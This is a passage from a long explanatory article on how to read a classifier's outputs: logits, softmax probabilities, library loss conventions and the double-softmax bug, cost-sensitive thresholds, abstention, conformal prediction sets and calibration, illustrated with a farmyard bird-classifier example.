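The constant can differ between photographs, so comparing one class's logit across photographs can also mislead. Suppose a second picture produces the logits (5.0, 4.9, 4.8). Its chicken logit of 5.0 is much higher than the farmyard photograph's 2.0, but its softmax values are about (0.367, 0.332, 0.301), so "chicken" is barely ahead. An attribution that divides a single logit among the pixels has the same problem.

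Cross-entropy loss doesn't determine the constant either. Its rates of change with respect to the three logits (−0.341, 0.242 and 0.099 for the photograph labelled "chicken") sum to zero, so raising all three logits by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Other parts of training, such as a penalty on large parameters, can affect the overall level of the logits, but that level has no agreed meaning in terms of birds.

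Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the softmax output, although adding a constant to all of them doesn't. Doubling them to (4.0, 2.0, 0.2) changes the output to about (0.864, 0.117, 0.019). Argmax stays at position 0, so the original and doubled logits are equivalent under a contract that covers only the predicted class, but not under one that covers probabilities.

A single logit has meaning on its own when the model uses a sigmoid instead of softmax. The sigmoid of z equals the first softmax value of the pair (z, 0), so the second logit is fixed at zero. A chicken logit of 2.0 then means odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favor of chicken.

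A reward model scores answers, and developers use it to train language models on people's preferences. In the usual method, the predicted chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is the sigmoid of a's score minus b's. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these predictions, just as adding the same number to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves its probabilities unchanged. A score of 3.1 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself. If the training data only compare answers to the same question, the added constant can even vary from one question to the next.

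### How software records the contract

Hugging Face's library keeps the label map in the model's configuration file. If the developer omits the label names, the software prints placeholders such as LABEL_0, which at least make the omission obvious.

Files rarely record the type of number as clearly. The ONNX format has an optional tag, called type denotation, that marks an input or output as an image, audio or text. In Tull and colleagues' terms, this tag is a form of abstract interpretation. The standard tags don't distinguish a logit from a probability, and both are stored as decimal numbers in a tensor of the same size.

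For the farmyard photograph, three vectors contain the same information about the classes:

| Type | Chicken | Duck | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Probabilities | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| Log-probabilities | −0.417 | −1.417 | −2.317 |

Loss functions in common libraries take inputs from different rows of this table. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.losses.CategoricalCrossentropy* documents the cross-entropy loss in Keras, a library for building neural networks. Unless the developer changes the from_logits setting, the function treats the model's output as a probability distribution. Posit's *loss_categorical_crossentropy* documents the same default in the version for the R programming language.

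PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* has the opposite convention. It expects logits and applies softmax as part of the loss. Another PyTorch loss, *NLLLoss*, expects log-probabilities, according to a copy of PyTorch's source code hosted by Android. A developer who moves a model from Keras to PyTorch without changing its layers can therefore give the loss the wrong kind of input.

A developer who passes log-probabilities to a function that expects logits still gets the right answer. Each log-probability in the table is the corresponding logit minus 2.417, so softmax turns both rows into the same probabilities. Passing logits to NLLLoss, which expects log-probabilities, is a serious mistake. NLLLoss takes the entry for the correct class and changes its sign, so for a photograph labelled "chicken" it would turn the logits into a loss of −2.0. Training could then lower the loss indefinitely by raising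 all the logits together, without learning to tell a chicken from a goose.

PyTorch's developers have tried to clarify the expected input type for cross-entropy loss. An older version of the documentation described the input as "raw, unnormalized scores". In *Update cross entropy documentation to metion logits clearly*, a contributor then changed the wording to mention logits and described the loss as "a common point of confusion". The current text adds that the logits don't need to be positive or sum to one.

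The labels passed to this loss also have types, which determine how PyTorch interprets them. It treats whole numbers as positions of classes and decimal numbers as a probability for each class. By default, the loss skips any example labeled −100. According to the documentation, users must ensure that decimal labels are valid probabilities. Its example of a mistake has a row of five "probabilities" that includes 2.0297 and −0.6075 and sums to about 2.84. PyTorch gives no warning and returns a loss of 4.64. After softmax converts the labels to valid probabilities, the loss for the same logits is 2.55.

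### Softmax applied twice

A developer who passes probabilities to a function that expects logits causes a well-known bug, in which softmax runs twice. Suppose the farmyard network already ends with softmax, and the app applies softmax again before it prints the result. The exponentials of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 are about 1.933, 1.274 and 1.104. They add up to 4.311, and dividing by that total gives

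$$(0.659,\ 0.242,\ 0.099) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.448,\ 0.296,\ 0.256)$$

The app now prints "chicken: 44.8%". Softmax preserves the order of the entries, so the bug doesn't change the predicted class for any photograph, and an accuracy test won't reveal it. The new numbers are also positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities.

After a second softmax, a model's outputs no longer work as probabilities, even if they did after the first. The entries of a probability vector differ by at most 1, so after the second softmax no entry can be more than about 2.718 times another. Even (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). With 1,000 classes, the highest possible value is about 0.0027. An app that refers a photograph to a person whenever the top value is below 0.9 would refer every photograph.

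Someone who knows about the bug can still recover the original vector, apart from rounding, by taking the logarithms of (0.448, 0.296, 0.256) and adding the same constant to each so that they sum to one. But the app labels the numbers incorrectly, so people who rely on the label will misread them.

The same bug has a different effect during training, where it occurs if a developer ends the network with softmax and then uses PyTorch's cross-entropy loss, which applies softmax again. The loss on the farmyard task then can't fall below −ln 0.576, or about 0.55, even for a perfect answer. With 1,000 classes, the loss is 6.91 for a network that spreads its output evenly and still 5.91 for a perfect one. A developer may mistake this high loss for a sign that the network is learning poorly.

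Training with the extra softmax can make the network's own output too extreme, whereas the bug in the app made the printed values too even. Of the ten identical photographs, seven are labelled "chicken", two "duck" and one "goose". The correct loss has its lowest average when the network returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With the extra softmax, the average is lowest when the network returns (1, 0, 0), because the second softmax turns even that output into only 0.576 for "chicken", which is still below 0.7. An app that displays the network's own output would then print "chicken: 100%" for a photograph that people labelled "chicken" seven times out of ten. The second softmax also changes how the parameters move during training, so accuracy may change too.

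### What automatic checks can catch

Software engineers have used "contract" in a related sense for decades. In design by contract, a programmer states what a function requires before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards, and a tool can check both. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023), Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues studied how people break such contracts in TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and scikit-learn. They read 1,565 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and extracted 413 contracts from the accepted answers.

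The most common kind, at 28 percent, restricts the value of a single argument. Another 16 percent require one function call to follow another at some point in the program. On average, 57 percent of the violations crashed the program, and about 15 percent made it behave wrongly without an error message. The share of silent errors may well be higher in practice, because people tend to ask for help with problems they have noticed, and the team kept only questions and answers that other users had rated highly.

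In one of Khairunnesa and colleagues' cases, a user gave TensorFlow's cross-entropy function a single logit, 0.45, and a single label, 0.2. Softmax of one number is always 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the loss is zero whatever the logit is. They classify this case under the contract that logits and labels must have the same shape. But both arrays in the user's code have one row and one column, so they satisfy that contract. The user's mistake was to apply a function for choosing among several classes to a single number.

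The team also found that the Keras and TensorFlow documentation doesn't mention many incorrect uses. Their example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. TensorFlow accepts it in any layer, but developers shouldn't use it in the output layer of a classifier that allows several labels at once.

*Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) presents DL Contract, a tool for catching such errors. According to a post about the paper, library authors write down the properties that a model and its function calls must have, and the tool checks them as the program runs. It slowed the team's test programs only slightly. Survey responses from twenty people who had used it to find and fix bugs suggested that it can be very helpful, but such a small survey doesn't show how many errors it would catch in ordinary use.

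The errors such a tool can catch depend on the clause it checks. A check that outputs are positive and sum to one would catch logits presented as probabilities, but the double-softmax output (0.448, 0.296, 0.256) would pass. Catching the double softmax takes a rule about the order of calls, such as one that forbids a softmax before PyTorch's cross-entropy loss. Neither check would catch a swap of "chicken" and "goose" in the label map, because the swap doesn't change the numbers or the function calls.

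## Reading the output as a predicted class

The decision rule in the farmyard contract chooses the largest entry of the output vector. Calling that entry the prediction makes a claim about which answer is best, and that claim depends on assumptions, though programmers apply the rule so routinely that "the largest entry is the prediction" sounds like a definition.

### When the largest entry is the best answer

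Suppose 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 are the true probabilities that the bird is a chicken, a duck or a goose. An app that answers "duck" is wrong whenever the bird isn't a duck, which has a probability of 1 − 0.242, or 0.758. In general, the answer k is wrong with probability

$$P(\text{error}) = 1 - p_k$$

The probability of being wrong is smallest for the class with the largest p_k, so no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average than choosing that class. Here "chicken" is wrong with probability 0.341 and "goose" with probability 0.901.

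In addition to true probabilities, the proof requires three assumptions: every mistake is equally bad, exactly one of the listed classes applies to each photograph, and the app must name a single class. All three often fail in practice.

### Mistakes with different costs

When mistakes have different costs, the best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, writes C(i, j) for the cost of predicting class i when the true class is j. The expected cost of predicting i for an input x is

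$$R(i \mid x) = \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, C(i, j)$$

If every mistake costs 1 and correct answers cost nothing, this sum equals 1 − p_i, and the best choice is again argmax.

Suppose a medical classifier gives a patient a 0.2 probability of having a disease. A missed case has a loss of 10, and a false alarm has a loss of 1.

| Decision | Cost if ill (probability 0.2) | Cost if healthy (probability 0.8) | Expected cost |
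|---|---|---|---|
| Refer for tests | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dismiss | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

The clinic should refer the patient, although argmax returns "healthy". For a patient with probability p of disease, the expected loss is 1 − p for referral and 10p for dismissal. Referral is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ 10p, or p ≥ 1/11 (about 0.091). If correct decisions incur no loss, the general threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed case, so it depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

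The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 percent if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds about 3.8 percent, but a $10 payment only above about 40 percent.

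People can also get the costs wrong. Elkan criticises a cost table that came with a well-known set of German loan data. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should cost the same. The error distorts the bank's total costs but happens not to change its decisions. Under both the published table and a corrected one, in which a refusal costs nothing and a repaid loan earns 1, the bank should refuse when the probability of default reaches 1/6.

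With three classes, the best answer may be a class with a fairly low probability in the vector. Suppose the farmyard app controls a feeder, and the chicken feed contains a medicine that harms ducks and geese. Treating either of them as a chicken costs 10, and every other mistake costs 1. The expected cost is then 3.41 for "chicken", 0.758 for "duck" and 0.901 for "goose", so the app should dispense duck feed. But if it also displays "duck", a farmer may think the bird is a duck when it is probably a chicken. "Predicted class" can mean either the most probable class or the class to act on, and these are guaranteed to be the same only when all mistakes cost the same.

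Software often hides this choice. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the function that returns a class uses a threshold of 0.5 by default when there are two classes. The library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes this default as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

### Classes that contain other classes

The farmyard classes exclude each other, but other labels can overlap, since every terrier is also a dog. If each entry is the true probability that its label applies, the entry for "dog" is always at least as large as the one for "terrier". Apart from ties, argmax would then never return "terrier", and if the list also contained "animal", it would never return "dog" either. The most general label is the most likely to be correct but the least informative, so a rule for choosing labels can only return "terrier" reliably if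 it gives specific answers some extra value.

Softmax creates the opposite problem. It divides a total of one among the labels, so "dog" and "terrier" can't both have probabilities near one. Deng, Ding and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs* (2014), replace softmax with a model that uses a graph of how labels relate. This is the refinement of argmax that Palacio and colleagues meant. A hierarchy edge from "dog" to "terrier" rules out a terrier that isn't a dog, and an exclusion edge between "dog" and "cat" rules out an animal that is both. Two labels without an edge, such as "husky" and "puppy", can apply together or separately.

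The model adds up the scores of the labels in each permitted combination and takes the exponential of the sum. It then divides by the total over all permitted combinations. With made-up scores of 0.8 for "dog", 0.5 for "terrier" and 1.0 for "cat", this gives

| Combination | Exponential of the summed scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None of the labels | 1.000 | 0.104 |
| Dog only | 2.226 | 0.232 |
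| Dog and terrier | 3.669 | 0.382 |
| Cat | 2.718 | 0.283 |

"Dog" applies in two of the rows, so its probability is about 0.61. Softmax would turn the same scores into 0.338 for "dog", 0.250 for "terrier" and 0.412 for "cat", and argmax would return "cat". Training the two models would produce different scores, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

Deng and colleagues tested their model on the 1,000 ImageNet classes after replacing many training labels with more general ones, so that some pictures of huskies were labelled only "dog". With 90 percent of the labels replaced, the model classified 55.3 percent of the test pictures correctly. A softmax that treated "dog" and "husky" as mutually exclusive reached 52.9 percent, and scoring each label separately gave only 9.3 percent. With 99 percent replaced, the model and the softmax tied at 41.5 percent. The team suggests that the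 softmax did well because most pictures labelled "dog" don't show a husky.

The test counted only answers among the 1,000 specific classes, so it is evidence that the graph helps in training, but it doesn't show whether people get more useful answers when a classifier can output a general class such as "dog". The graph also can't express relations that hold usually but not always, such as taxis being yellow. Ding and Deng (2015), in *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models*, replaced the strict rules with softer ones and reported better results than the original model.

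### Several correct labels

A photograph of a mixed flock needs several labels, but argmax returns only one. If the app uses the sigmoid values (0.881, 0.731 and 0.525), it reports all three kinds of bird at a threshold of 0.5 and only chickens at 0.8. Each class can have its own threshold, calculated with the clinic's formula if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each wrong label. A farmer who considers a missed goose four times as bad as a false alarm should set the goose threshold at 1/5, regardless of her threshold for chickens.

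Using a separate threshold for each label doesn't always produce the list that is most likely to be entirely right. Suppose a photograph shows only chickens with probability 0.4, only ducks with probability 0.3, and both with probability 0.3. Chickens then have a total probability of 0.7 and ducks 0.6, so both pass a threshold of 0.5. But "chickens and ducks" is entirely right with probability 0.3, while "only chickens" is entirely right with probability 0.4. The longer list still has fewer errors on average, 0.7 compared with 0.9, counting missing labels as errors. The choice between them depends on whether one error makes the whole answer count as wrong.

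### The option not to answer

A classifier with a closed label set assigns one of its labels to every input, even an input that belongs to none of the classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can reject an input instead of making a prediction. It distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to several classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data.

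C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for ambiguous inputs in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and declining to answer costs c, perhaps because a person then has to look at the photograph. Naming the top class has an expected cost of 1 minus its probability. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the resulting rule for any number of classes, which is to decline when

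$$\max_k p_k \le 1 - c$$

If c is 0.2, the farmyard photograph is referred to a person, because 0.659 is below 0.8. An app that refers every photograph with a top value below 0.9 is using a c of 0.1, which treats a referral as one tenth as bad as a mistake. With three classes, referring is never the better choice if c is above 2/3, because the top probability is always at least 1/3.

Chow's rule assumes true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

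The rule doesn't deal with the tractor either, because softmax might give it a value of 0.97 for "chicken", which passes any of these thresholds. The graph model of Deng and colleagues includes a "none of the labels" combination. For three exclusive classes, it adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, which turns the farmyard vector into (0.605, 0.223, 0.090) and leaves 0.082 for "none". But if every training photograph shows one of the three birds, training lowers the loss by shrinking the value for "none", so there is little reason to expect a high "none" value for a tractor.

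Much current work studies abstention as selective classification, in which the classifier gives each input a confidence score, often its largest softmax value, and answers only when the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such classifiers with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. If a classifier is right on 80 percent of photographs, the ideal ranking would let it answer that 80 percent without a mistake. At 90 percent coverage, its accuracy would be 0.8/0.9, or about 89 percent.

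Real classifiers fall short of this ideal because some pictures are ambiguous, some models are too weak, and confidence scores often rank the pictures badly. Small test samples, imperfect training and changed conditions add to the gap. Adjusting the scores to match the model's accuracy does little to improve the ranking. If the adjustment keeps the pictures in the same order, a classifier that answers only for the 80 percent with the highest scores will answer for the same pictures as before.

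On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that dividing all logits by a constant, a common adjustment, made confidence match accuracy more closely but hardly narrowed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most. The gap widened when the test pictures were distorted or came from a different hospital than the training pictures. This is a serious weakness because users most need a classifier to abstain in unfamiliar conditions. Their measure also counts all mistakes equally, so it would give the clinic's missed cases the same weight as its false alarms.

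Researchers now also apply abstention to language models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies when a model should stop partway through its reasoning. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studies abstention on scientific questions and aims for few mistakes among the answers given, at a coverage the user can control, rather than high accuracy over all questions.

### Answering with a set of classes

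A classifier can also return several candidates, such as "chicken or duck". Conformal prediction builds such sets with a guaranteed error rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes it as testing every possible label in turn.

For the farmyard app, a developer could set aside 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training. She gives each a strangeness score, for instance 1 minus the softmax value of its correct class. For a new photograph, she computes the score that each class would have if it were the correct one, and counts how many of the 99 photographs score at least as high. Adding 1 to the count and dividing by 100 gives a p-value. If she accepts an error rate ε of 0.1, the set contains every class with a p-value above 0.1. With invented counts, the result might be

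| Candidate | Strangeness score | Photographs at least as strange | p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.341 | 40 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Duck | 0.758 | 14 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Goose | 0.901 | 6 | 0.07 | No |

The set contains the correct class with probability at least 1 − ε, here 90 percent, even if the softmax values are poor probabilities. This guarantee requires the old and new photographs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. If the 99 old photographs all show birds and the new one shows a tractor, that condition fails and the guarantee does not apply.

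The guarantee covers the sets as a whole, and it is easy to misread when a set contains one class. Suppose a classifier with only two classes, "chicken" and "other", has an error rate of 5 percent. It returns an empty set for 1 percent of photographs, one class for 60 percent and both classes for 39 percent. Empty sets are always wrong and sets with both classes never are, so the one-class sets must account for the remaining 4 percentage points of error. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the general formula:

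$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{one class}) = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one class})}$$

In the example this is 0.04/0.6, or about 6.7 percent, so a user who expects a 5 percent error rate among the one-class answers is too optimistic. The formula is exact only for a version of the method that receives each correct label before the next prediction, and other versions need adjustments. A user who accepts only one-class answers may get few of them. On one chemical dataset, the team's simple classifier returned a single class for at most about 40 percent of the cases.

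Coverage of 90 percent is an average over photographs. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that sets can reach it by covering only the easy cases. If nine in ten photographs show adult birds and the rest show chicks, the sets could include the right class for every adult and no chick. A farmer with a photograph of a chick would want 90 percent coverage for that photograph, but *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that conformal prediction can't offer a nontrivial guarantee for each individual input. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) discusses a weaker goal, coverage for chosen groups, which a developer could pursue here by setting aside separate photographs of chicks.

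### Who should make the decision

People disagree about whether a classifier should return a decision at all, since the best decision depends on how bad each kind of error is. Elkan recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities and computing the decision from them. The main argument for this is that users weigh the errors differently. A clinic that considers a missed case only three times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1/4, so it would dismiss the patient with a probability of 0.2 whom the other clinic refers. If the software returned only "healthy", neither clinic could apply its own threshold.

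Costs and class frequencies can also change after training, as Perello Nieto notes in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*. Suppose half of the patients in the training data had the disease, but only 5 percent do in a new clinic. If ill patients otherwise look the same in both places, and healthy patients do too, Elkan's correction turns an output of 0.2 into about 0.013. The new clinic can make this correction only if it receives the model's numerical output, not just the predicted class.

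There are also good reasons to return a decision. Many systems act without anyone reading their output, as when a bank approves or refuses a card payment, so their software must include a decision rule. Decisions can also be easier to learn than probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that if declining costs 0.2, a classifier only has to determine whether a probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Developers can therefore train for the decision directly. Elkan himself suggests a similar approach for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases correctly. He recommends finding a good threshold by trial on data instead of calculating it from costs.

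A system can return the vector along with a decision and the costs used to make it. This seems better than returning only a class name when users' costs differ, because the name alone leaves out information they need. But the vector helps them only if its numbers are accurate enough. If only 5 in 100 patients with an output of 0.2 have the disease, the clinic with the threshold of 1/11 still refers them all, at an average cost of 0.95 per patient, although dismissing them would cost 0.5 on average.

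## Reading the output as a probability

The clinic's threshold of 1/11 and the percentage on the farmer's screen make sense only if the classifier's numbers are probabilities. Softmax can't establish that they are, because it turns any three numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The argument for treating them as probabilities is based on how the classifier was trained, and each premise of that argument can be false.

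### Three readings of 65.9%

A farmer who sees "chicken: 65.9%" can read it as a frequency, meaning that about 66 in 100 of the photographs to which the app gives a chicken score of about 66% show a chicken. She could check this by collecting such photographs and counting the chickens. The frequency applies to the group of photographs, since any single bird either is or isn't a chicken.

The farmer can also read 0.66 as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone with this evidence should expect a chicken. She should then be willing to pay up to 66 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if the bird is a chicken. The number now applies to the single bird, but a classifier doesn't make bets, so this reading amounts to advice that the farmer adopt 0.66 as her own estimate. That is sensible if the frequency claim holds and she knows nothing else about the bird. She should ignore the app if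 she knows that all the chickens are locked in the barn.

The most cautious reading is that 0.659 is only a score. It ranks chicken above duck and goose, but we can't infer from it how often such answers are right. A score is enough for argmax, but not for calculating the clinic's expected costs.

### Why training should produce probabilities

The argument for the frequency reading has four premises:

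1. The entries of the output vector are positive and sum to one.
2. Training minimises a proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones.
3. The network can represent the true probabilities, and training finds parameters that do so.
4. New photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs.

If all four hold, the first entry for a photograph x is the share of chickens among photographs like x.

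Cross-entropy loss satisfies the second premise, and the proof is short. Suppose a share q_k of the photographs identical to x belongs to class k. For the ten identical photographs with seven "chicken" labels, two "duck" and one "goose", q is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the network returns p for all of them, its average loss is

$$\bar{L}(p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

Subtracting the average loss that it would have if it returned q leaves

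$$\bar{L}(p) - \bar{L}(q) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

This difference, known as relative entropy, is never negative. The logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. Taking t to be p_k/q_k gives

$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - \sum_k q_k = 0$$

The left side is the difference with its sign reversed, so the difference is at least zero, and it is zero only if p equals q. (A class with q_k = 0 drops out of the first sum and doesn't affect the conclusion.) The last step holds because both vectors sum to one. Without that constraint, the network could lower its loss by making every entry larger.

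| Output for the ten photographs | Average loss |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.802 |
| (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) | 0.807 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.972 |
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.099 |

The loss is lowest at the true shares but nearly as low at 0.659, so training needs many examples to distinguish the two.

Bridle (1990), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, assumed that a classifier should return the conditional probabilities of the classes, and introduced softmax because separate sigmoids give positive outputs that need not sum to one. He derived the loss from relative entropy and also gave it a more intuitive meaning. If a program picked a class for each training example at random, using the probabilities in the output vector, minimising the loss would maximise its chance of getting every label right.

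Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, collected the theory and tested it. They proved the result for squared error and for a version of cross-entropy that scores each output separately, and they traced the two-class case for squared error back to a 1973 textbook. For squared error, the expected loss on output k splits into two parts:

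$$E\left[(p_k - y_k)^2 \mid x\right] = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1 - q_k)$$

The network can't change the second part, so the best it can do is to make p_k equal q_k.

The tests used data generated with known probabilities, with a single number as the input. With 4,000 training examples per class and 24 units in the middle layer, the network's outputs followed the true probabilities closely. They also summed to nearly one, although nothing in that network forced them to. The fit was worse with 1,000 examples per class or with only four units. Across the three kinds of model in the study, the estimates were worst where there were few training examples.

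### Positive numbers that sum to one

The first premise is true of every softmax classifier, but it gives very little support to the conclusion. Dividing the farmyard logits by 2 gives (1.0, 0.5, 0.05), and softmax turns these into about (0.502, 0.304, 0.194). This vector obeys the same axioms as (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) and has the same largest entry. At most one of the two can be the true conditional distribution for the photograph, and we can't tell which, if either, from the vectors alone.

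*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) argues that forcing a network's output to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't guarantee that the network combines its inputs by the rules of probability. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, both occur with probability 0.14, but a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 can learn to return some other number between 0 and 1.

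In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun (1990) considered networks whose outputs did not satisfy the axioms of probability. They proposed, among other things, treating the trained network as a preprocessor and estimating the probabilities from its outputs with ordinary statistical methods. This is still a good way to think about a softmax vector, which someone has to compare with labelled examples before treating its entries as probabilities.

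### Losses with a different minimum

Some plausible losses are not proper. One example is 1 − p_c, the share of the vector assigned to the wrong classes. For the ten identical photographs, the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which matches the class frequencies, has an average loss of 0.46, while (1, 0, 0) has an average loss of 0.30. Training with this loss therefore favors putting all the probability on the most common class, even when that class is only slightly more common than the next.

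Developers also change cross-entropy in ways that move its minimum. If one class is rare, they may multiply the loss on its examples by a weight. With weights w_k, the best output is proportional to w_k q_k instead of q_k. Counting each goose five times would change the best output for the ten photographs from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.143, 0.357). A user who knows the weights can divide them out, but the weights seldom come with the model. Richard and Lippmann warned against the related habit of selecting examples that a network often confuses and training on more of them. They noted that this can spoil the probability estimates and may not even reduce the number of errors.

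Label smoothing moves some of the weight in a one-hot label from the correct class to the others. Developers use it because it can improve accuracy. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and three classes, the label for a chicken becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). A network that matches these labels perfectly will return 0.933 for a bird that is certain to be a chicken, so its output understates the probability.

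### What training finds

The third premise has two parts. Whether a network can represent the true probabilities depends on how complicated they are. Bridle observes that for two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a sigmoid of one weighted sum has exactly the right form. Ito and Srinivasan, in *Bayesian decision theory on three layered neural networks*, show that a small network suffices for two classes if the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is a low-degree polynomial, as it is for most familiar distributions. Nobody knows the corresponding function for photographs of birds, but modern networks are so large that capacity is rarely the main concern.

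Their size is a problem for the second part. The proof concerns the average loss over all photographs, but training uses only a sample, in which each picture usually appears once, with one label. A network large enough to tell every training picture apart can lower its training loss by returning nearly (1, 0, 0) for each picture of a chicken, even if one in four similar pictures shows a duck. Once the network classifies a training photograph correctly, it can always lower its loss on that photograph by scaling up its logits. For the farmyard photograph labelled "chicken", doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.42 to 0.15, and tripling them cuts it to 0.05.

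*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 whose probabilities got worse while its classifications improved. Late in training, its cross-entropy loss on test images began to rise while its error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept training.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call overfitting one possible reason why a network that minimised a proper loss can still give poor probabilities. It may not be the whole explanation, as they also point to theoretical work on simpler models in which calibration can improve as well as worsen as parameters are added.

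### Photographs from somewhere else

Even perfect probabilities are correct only for a particular population. Suppose the training photographs showed the three birds equally often, and the app moves to a farm where 80 percent of the birds are ducks. Richard and Lippmann describe a correction like Elkan's that works for any number of classes. The user divides each output by the class's share in the training data, multiplies it by the new share and rescales the results to sum to one. With 10 percent chickens and 10 percent geese on the new farm, (0.659, 0.242, 0.099) becomes about (0.245, 0.719, 0.037), and the bird is now probably a duck. The user needs only a count of the birds, not new photographs, but the correction requires each kind of bird to look the same on both farms.

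It can't help with a bird that isn't in the label map. Nakjai and colleagues argue that softmax outputs are conditional on an unstated assumption, that the input belongs to one of the trained classes. Writing s for that assumption, they distinguish

$$P(k \mid x) \quad \text{from} \quad P(k \mid x, s)$$

They generated data from four classes with known probabilities and trained networks on three of them. When the missing class made up 10 percent of the population, the outputs were close to both the ordinary probabilities and the probabilities conditional on the example belonging to one of the three trained classes. When it made up 94 percent, the outputs' mean squared difference from the ordinary probabilities was 0.188, but from the conditional ones it was still below 0.001. So if half of all photographs like the farmer's show turkeys, an accurate conditional probability of 0.659 for "chicken"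 corresponds to an ordinary probability of about 0.33.

The experiment supports the conditional reading under favourable conditions. All the classes had bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, so the true probabilities had a form that a very small network could represent. The test points came only from the three trained classes, so the experiment did not test how the outputs behave for inputs that resemble none of them.

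*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about how networks built from weighted sums and ReLU behave on those inputs. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant.

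As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the highest rate is tied, the logit with that rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, and its softmax value approaches one. For example, if the three logits are 0.2α, 0.1α and 0, the first softmax value is 0.665 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and above 0.9999 at α = 100. The theorem holds for almost every direction as long as no two classes have identical weights within a region, and identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network.

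Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because a gap that grows without limit still does so at half the speed.

The theorem shows that a network won't necessarily become unsure as its inputs become stranger. It doesn't directly cover photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum, so it doesn't prove that a tractor will get 0.97 for "chicken". A radial basis function network does become unsure, because each of its logits is a sum of bumps centred on training examples, and all the bumps fade with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that its softmax values approach 1/K far from the data, where K is the number of classes. For ordinary networks, they propose adding noise images to the training data and penalising high softmax values on them. This lowered the values on noise and on unrelated pictures without harming accuracy on the original task.

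### Weaker and stronger forms of calibration

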